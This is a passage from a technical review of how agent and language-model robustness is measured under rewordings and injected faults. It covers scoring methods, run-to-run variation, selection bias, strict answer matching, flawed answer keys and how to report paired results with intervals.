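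Bellibatlu and colleagues keep unusually thorough records. They log every call to a judge, with the settings and the model name that the provider reported. Each part of the dataset has a hash, a short code computed from the text, which changes if anyone edits that text. A program runs 32 checks whenever the dataset changes, and a check that cannot read its data counts as failed. They also record refusals separately from unreadable answers. One judge declined about a quarter of the relevance questions, which came from a medical collection, and treating those refusals as rejections would have wrongly counted them against the samples.

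A change to the generator, its prompt or settings, the simulated customer, the scoring rule or the task data requires a new review. For example, a rewording that was harmless when the airline had no early flights may become invalid after someone adds one to the task data. New agents don't require a full review, but a stronger agent may find a correct solution that the reviewers and the answer key missed, so its failures are worth checking.

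Published studies differ widely in how much review they do. Huang and colleagues and Chen and Besenk compared their filters with human labels. Cho and colleagues measured false alarms by hand, and they note that this was not done for METAL, an earlier framework for testing language models in the same way. Romanou and colleagues used both people and a model, while Ludwick and Hsiao used only a model. The *JudgeSense* researchers had no independent check of whether their 40 pairs of instructions were equivalent. A model-based check had approved every pair, but they disregarded it because it used the program that created the pairs. They published all the instructions so that readers can check the pairs themselves.

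Gupta's formal definition assumes that a rewording preserves the task. The Princeton study relies on its prompt to GPT-4o to ensure this, and its automatic filter can't detect when a rewording drops a constraint. Because the study stores its rewordings, a reviewer could label a random sample and estimate how much of each agent's lost accuracy is due to rewordings that changed the task.

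## From raw results to a robustness score

Chance can make a robust agent look fragile even if every rewording is valid and every fault reaches the agent. A perturbation test produces a table of passes and failures, often with several runs of each task in each condition, which is then converted into a score. The scoring method determines how much chance affects the result. Rabanser and colleagues use a capped ratio, Gupta uses a "reliability surface", and Romanou and colleagues split the variance of the results into two parts.

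### The capped ratio

The Princeton score is the robustness ratio, capped at 1. A ratio above 1 is usually due to luck. The cap removes that good luck, but bad luck still lowers the score, so the two no longer cancel out.

Suppose an agent's true accuracy is 70% in both conditions, and the tester runs the 26 checked airline tasks five times in each, for 130 runs per condition. If every run independently has a 70% chance of success, each measured accuracy has a standard error (the typical size of its chance error) of √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 130), or 4 percentage points. The ratio of the two then has a standard error of about 0.08. About half of all such tests would give a score of 1, and the others would fall below it. For a bell-shaped distribution, the average shortfall is 0.4 standard errors:

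expected score ≈ 1 − 0.4 × 0.08 ≈ 0.97

The cap would therefore lower a perfectly robust agent's score by about 0.03. If the tester ran each perturbed task only once, as Princeton probably did with format changes, the expected score would be just under 0.95. Averaging the scores for faults, formats and rewording doesn't correct this, because the cap lowers all three.

The size of this bias depends on how consistent the agent is. An agent that passes the same 70% of tasks on every run scores exactly 1. Rabanser and colleagues measure outcome consistency as the average of (2*p* − 1)² over the tasks, where *p* is the agent's success rate on a task. If that average is *C*, the average run-to-run variance is (1 − *C*) ÷ 4. When every task has a 70% success rate, *C* is 0.16 and the variance is 0.21, as in the example. With a *C* of 0.6, the variance is 0.10 and the expected score rises to about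 0.98. An inconsistent agent therefore looks less robust, even though the study treats consistency and robustness as separate properties.

Princeton's *Robustness on τ-bench (airline, original)* scores 13 agents on all 50 airline tasks under faults, format changes and rewording. If a perturbation had no effect, about half of its scores should be 1.00. Six of the 13 fault scores and seven of the 13 format scores are 1.00, and both sets average 0.97, which could be due to chance alone. Only one rewording score is 1.00, and the average is 0.89, so rewording very probably lowered success, though invalid rewordings could be part of the reason.

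The table also shows why the ratio should be reported with clean accuracy. Two agents have an overall robustness of 0.94, but one completes 58.8% of the clean tasks and the other 32.0%. Multiplying each agent's clean accuracy by its rewording score gives its accuracy on reworded tasks, about 54% and 27%, which is what an airline would want to know.

### The reliability surface

Gupta's ReliabilityBench keeps the level of accuracy and varies three things at once:

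R(*k*, ε, λ) = the average chance, over all tasks, that *k* runs in a row succeed

Here ε is the level of rewording and λ is the level of faults. Requiring several successes in a row penalizes inconsistency. An agent with a 90% chance of success on each independent run has an 81% chance of succeeding twice in a row. The surface can also show how an agent performs when a request is reworded and a tool fails in the same run, a combination the Princeton tests don't include.

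The experiment covers a small part of this surface. Gupta used 20 tasks, three levels of rewording and two levels of faults, and ran each combination only twice (*k* = 2). Gupta tested two older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, each in two agent designs. ReAct alternates between reasoning and tool calls, and Reflexion adds written reflections on what went wrong. That makes 480 runs per model. Another 320 runs tested separate types of fault, for a total of 1,280.

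That total sounds large, but the main claims depend on much smaller numbers. The counts below follow from the published percentages and the design.

| Claim | Published figures | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording lowers the success of Gemini 2.0 Flash | 96.9% to 88.1% | 155 and 141 of 160 runs |
| ReAct recovers from faults more often than Reflexion | 80.9% against 67.3% | 38 of 47 and 35 of 52 faults |
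| ReAct does better over the whole surface | 0.900 against 0.875 | Probably 108 and 105 of 120 pairs of runs |
| Rate limits do more harm than mixed faults | 93.75% against 96.25% | 75 and 77 of 80 runs |
| GPT-4o is no more reliable than Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.62 points lower | 3 of 480 runs |

The recovery gap is 13.5 percentage points, with a standard error of about 8.7 points. The 95% interval therefore runs from −3 to +31, so the two designs could be equally good at recovering. The interval is probably too narrow, because it treats each fault as independent when several may have occurred in the same task. Gupta concludes that Reflexion's extra reflection may make faults worse, but the data don't establish that.

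The claim about rate limits is even weaker, since it depends on two runs. The largest gap between any two fault types is four runs (79 successes with timeouts, 75 with rate limits), and a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in five. The comparison of models is also imprecise. GPT-4o cost 82 times as much and did slightly worse, but with 480 runs per model, it could still be about 3 points better.

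The drop under rewording is better supported. If the runs were independent, the 95% interval for the loss would be about 3 to 14 points. But each task accounts for eight of the 160 runs at each level, so two tasks that always failed after rewording could produce all 14 extra failures. In that case the drop would reflect two tasks, or two bad rewordings, rather than a general effect of rewording. Gupta doesn't report results by task, so readers can't check whether this happened.

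According to a chart caption in the paper, the steepest drop occurs at the lighter level, which has only synonyms, new date formats and reordering. The distractors and mid-task corrections at the highest level may therefore not be the main cause of the decline. Half of the runs behind the 96.9% baseline had injected faults, so the baseline isn't fully clean.

Raising λ on the surface changes the kinds of fault as well as their frequency, so a slope along this axis mixes two effects. The light setting has timeouts, delays and empty responses, and the medium one adds rate limits, renamed fields and out-of-date data. Gupta reports that reliability falls from 96.88% with no rewording or faults to 84.0% with both. Neither figure can be a share of the 40 pairs of runs at one point for one model, because neither gives a whole number of pairs. The 96.88% matches the pooled figure for all unreworded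 runs, so the paper gives no usable estimate of the combined effect.

### Splitting the variance

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou and colleagues arrange each model's results in a grid, with a row for every question and a column for every version of its text. Each cell is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The variance of the whole grid then has two parts:

total variance = variance between questions + average variance within a question

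The first part reflects item difficulty, because some questions get correct answers in nearly every version and others in almost none. The second reflects prompt sensitivity, because it grows when answers to the same question switch between right and wrong across versions. The brittleness score is the second part divided by the total.

Suppose a model always answers six of ten questions correctly, always gets two wrong, and gets the last two right in half of their versions. Its accuracy is 70%, and the total variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Each of the last two questions has a variance of 0.25 and the other eight have none, so the average variance within a question is 0.05. The brittleness score is 0.05 ÷ 0.21, or 24%.

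This method detects changes that the ratio misses. If a rewording breaks ten tasks and fixes ten others, the ratio is 1.00 even though 20 outcomes have changed. But the brittleness score doesn't show whether the changes did any harm on balance.

Prompt sensitivity makes up roughly half of the variance for most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter for the two commercial models. Because each version ran only once, this share also includes ordinary run-to-run variation, so Romanou and colleagues call it an upper bound on the effect of the perturbations. In the example, the two unstable questions would look the same if the model guessed at them every time, whatever the wording.

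The bound is probably fairly tight for Claude Opus 4.5, which ran at temperature zero and mostly had to answer with one letter. It would be much looser for an agent that takes dozens of steps. A tester who ran every version several times could split the second part again, into the effect of wording and ordinary variation between runs. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) used the same kind of split for repeated answers to unchanged questions. In its comparisons between pairs of models, variation between repeated answers was typically larger than variation between questions.

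The brittleness score also depends on the benchmark. Prompt sensitivity accounts for more than half of the variance on MMLU and GPQA. Romanou and colleagues suggest that many models have reached similar levels of competence on these benchmarks, which leaves sensitivity to wording as the main difference between them. Guessing could be another reason, at least on GPQA's graduate-level questions, because almost any change in the text can alter a guess.

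### Run-to-run variation as the floor

A perturbation result means little until the tester knows how much two clean runs differ. In Kraishan's study, two clean runs of the same task by the same model ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. With a timeout, a renamed parameter or a corrupted result, the rate was less than 5 points lower, a difference that ordinary variation could explain. A tester who assumed that clean runs always match would have attributed a drop of about 40 points to each perturbation.

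Only the missing-tool fault, at 39.9%, was clearly below the floor. The 95% intervals, which account for repeated use of the same tasks, are 28% to 52% for a missing tool and 53% to 73% for clean runs. The other faults may still do harm, since a study of 24 tasks could easily miss a loss of a few points.

The floor also differs between models. Claude Haiku 4.5 without extended reasoning matched its own clean runs 84.4% of the time, while both DeepSeek models and the Qwen3 reasoning model did so only 41.7% of the time. A single pooled floor would make the less consistent models look fragile. Two different end states may both be acceptable or both be wrong, so disagreement between them is not the same as failure.

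Kraishan used a temperature of 1.0, which encourages variation, but a temperature of zero doesn't eliminate variation. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran 12 combinations of model, scaffold and temperature ten times each on 500 programming tasks. The gap between a combination's best and worst scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. One combination at temperature zero scored from 19.8% to 25.2%. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their text, and these small differences led to different solutions.

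Scores vary more on smaller benchmarks. A standard deviation of 1.5 points on 500 tasks, typical of these results, would correspond to about 6.6 points, or 1.7 tasks, on a benchmark of 26 similar tasks. Many of the gaps in the airline results are no larger than that.

Newer models' results still vary from run to run. *LEAF* (2026), a test of models that control robots, repeated attempts at tasks the model had previously failed. Claude Opus 5.5 had the same outcome in 90.0% of 60 paired attempts, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 72.2% of 72. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, three runs of one task scored between 0 and 0.679, although the software started in the same state each time.

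### Choosing only tasks the agent has solved

A robustness score can overstate an agent's fragility if the tester perturbs only tasks that the agent completed in one clean run and takes 100% as the baseline. Excluding the other tasks seems sensible, since the agent has no success on them to lose. But one success may have been luck, and some of the chosen tasks would fail on a second clean run too. The tester would wrongly attribute those failures to the perturbation.

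Gupta's travel tasks show how large this error can be. Without faults, the ReAct agent succeeded in 87.5% of single runs and in both runs of 75.0% of pairs. Among tasks that succeeded on the first run, the expected success rate on the second is therefore:

0.750 ÷ 0.875 = 0.86

A tester who kept only the tasks solved on the first run would measure a robustness ratio of 0.86 without any perturbation at all. (The percentages fit just four tasks run twice, so they are an illustration and not a good estimate.)

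The bias is worst when success is a matter of luck on every task. If each task has a 70% chance of success, the chosen tasks will succeed only 70% of the time on a rerun, and the agent will seem to have lost 30% of its ability. If every task always passes or always fails, there is no bias. The same caution applies to Gurram's count of correctly completed tasks that went wrong after an argument swap, because some of them would have gone wrong on a rerun without the swap. Gurram's error rates over all the tasks avoid the problem because they also count tasks that changed from wrong to right.

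To avoid bias, a tester who keeps only solvable tasks can use one set of clean runs to select them and a fresh set to measure the baseline.

### Whether strict scoring creates the drop

A model can give the right answer in an unexpected form and get no credit for it. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from this kind of scoring error. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates, which varied the instructions and the answer format but not the questions. They compared conventional scoring with a language-model judge that decided whether each response meant the same as the correct answer.

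The scoring method sometimes made a large difference. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, conventional scoring took the option to which the model assigned the highest probability as its answer. The accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 then ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. Across four open models, the average rank correlation between templates rose from 0.30 with conventional scoring to 0.92 with the judge, so the models ranked in nearly the same order whichever template was used.

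The problem is strict matching, and a scoring program that avoids it can produce rankings as stable as a judge's. On a benchmark of mathematics problems, the conventional program could recognize equivalent expressions, and both its rankings and the judge's scored 0.96 for stability.

Some sensitivity remains, however. People checked the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions, the answers were all right or all wrong. For the other 27%, the outcome depended on the template, and on GPQA the figure was 48%. Hua and colleagues read these results as evidence of stability. Average accuracy was stable, but gains and losses on individual questions can cancel out in an average, and the template can still determine whether a user who asks one question gets a right answer.

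This partly reconciles the study with *Brittlebench*, whose brittleness score counts every such switch. The two studies also changed different things, since Romanou and colleagues altered the questions themselves. Strict scoring may still explain some of the losses in *Brittlebench*, where models had to answer multiple-choice questions with a letter. For example, putting quotation marks around the text cut Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy to about the level of random guessing. The quotation marks may have confused the model, but it may also have given answers that the scoring program couldn't interpret.

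End-state checks mostly avoid this problem. They test whether Mia Li has a reservation on the $255 connection, however the agent words its confirmation. τ-bench is still somewhat affected because it also checks for facts in the replies by literal match. GAIA's strict matching makes it more sensitive to wording, which could account for part of the gap between the two benchmarks' rewording scores. Having a judge rescore the stored GAIA answers from both conditions would show how much.

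End-state checks can still miss side effects. In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 reached the goal almost equally often (87.6% and 88.1%), but their scores differed by 16.4 points when the scoring included side effects. If a fault made an agent cause more side effects but still reach the goal, a check on the goal alone would give the agent a perfect robustness score.

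### Wrong answer keys

No scoring method works if the stored answer is wrong. The main Princeton results leave out 24 flawed tasks of the 50 in the airline set, including some with wrong stored answers.

Different types of benchmark error affect a robustness score differently. Tasks that are impossible to pass with or without the perturbation lower both accuracies by the same proportion. If half of the benchmark is impossible to pass, the ratio of the two accuracies stays the same, but the drop in percentage points is half as large and harder to distinguish from chance.

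That fits what Rabanser and colleagues found when they compared the full set with the checked subset. Accuracy and predictability rose on the checked tasks, but robustness didn't improve reliably. Predictability rose because an agent no longer seemed overconfident when it was right and the answer key was wrong.

But some of the 24 flawed tasks can be passed. Four of the 13 agents score above 52% on the full set, which would be the maximum if all 24 were impossible. Flawed tasks that can be passed are more dangerous for a robustness test than impossible ones. If an answer key wrongly expects no booking, an agent that gives up after a fault will pass, while one that recovers and makes the booking will fail. If an instruction is ambiguous, rewording it may favor one interpretation and raise or lower the score. The tester therefore has to correct or remove flawed tasks before running either condition.

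### What to report

The main result should be the difference for each task between its success rate when perturbed and when clean, averaged over the tasks. This is a paired comparison, because each task serves as its own control. Suppose a tester runs 26 tasks five times each in the clean condition and five times with rewordings, and gets these changes:

| Number of tasks | Change in success rate |
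|---|---|
| 18 | None |
| 4 | −40 points |
| 2 | −80 points |
| 2 | +20 points |

If an agent succeeds in 91 of 130 clean runs and 77 of 130 reworded runs, its robustness ratio is 0.85 and its success rate changes by an average of −10.8 points. The standard deviation of the 26 per-task changes is 26.1 points. Dividing that by √26 gives a standard error of 5.1 points, so the 95% interval runs from −21.3 to −0.2. Rewording probably lowers this agent's success, but the loss could be tiny or very large, which the ratio alone doesn't show.

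Pairing can make a test more sensitive. Wang calculates that two typical models with about 50% accuracy on a set of 164 programming questions must differ by 11 points before an unpaired test can detect the difference. Pairing lowers this threshold to 8 points, or to between 2 and 4 points when combined with averaging over repeated answers. An agent compared with itself under a mild perturbation should benefit at least as much.

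The interval should treat tasks, not runs, as the independent units, because runs of the same task tend to succeed or fail together. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) does this with a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws 15 tasks at random from the original 15, with repeats allowed, and keeps all five runs of each. Intervals that treat every run as independent are typically about 1.5 times narrower, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

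Sometimes the independent unit is larger than a task. *Task Success Is Not Enough* built its 201 tasks from 47 templates, so it draws whole templates rather than individual tasks. *RealSWE* (2026), which compares how coding agents handle different styles of request, groups tasks from the same software project. In Princeton's rewordings, the five versions of a task form one unit.

Extra runs can't make up for a shortage of tasks. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, show this for an agent's average success rate on *M* tasks with *N* runs each:

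variance of the average = (variance between tasks + run-to-run variance ÷ *N*) ÷ *M*

With 26 tasks, a variance between tasks of 0.12 and a run-to-run variance of 0.09, the standard error is 9.0 percentage points with one run per task, 7.3 with five, and 6.8 even with unlimited runs. These figures apply to estimates of performance on the wider population of similar tasks. If the tester cares only about these 26, enough runs can make the error as small as desired. A paired comparison replaces the variance between tasks with the variance in how much the perturbation affects each task, which is usually smaller but also remains however many runs are added.

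The clean condition needs at least as many runs as the perturbed one. The tester should also calculate the robustness score between two halves of the clean runs. If that score is 0.97 with nothing changed, a score of 0.96 under faults is no evidence of fragility.

Reports should also state, alongside the result, the share of runs in which the fault reached the agent and the share of rewordings that reviewers found valid in a random sample. Otherwise, a reader can't tell whether an agent that did well was robust or hardly disturbed by the test, or whether one that did badly was fragile or had received impossible tasks.

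Before starting, the tester should work out how small a drop the test could detect, as Bjarnason and colleagues recommend. If the changes vary between tasks as much as in the example, a test with 26 tasks has an 80% chance of detecting a loss of about 14 points. Having the same chance of detecting a 5-point loss would require about 210 tasks, more than GAIA's 165 questions and the 26 airline tasks combined.
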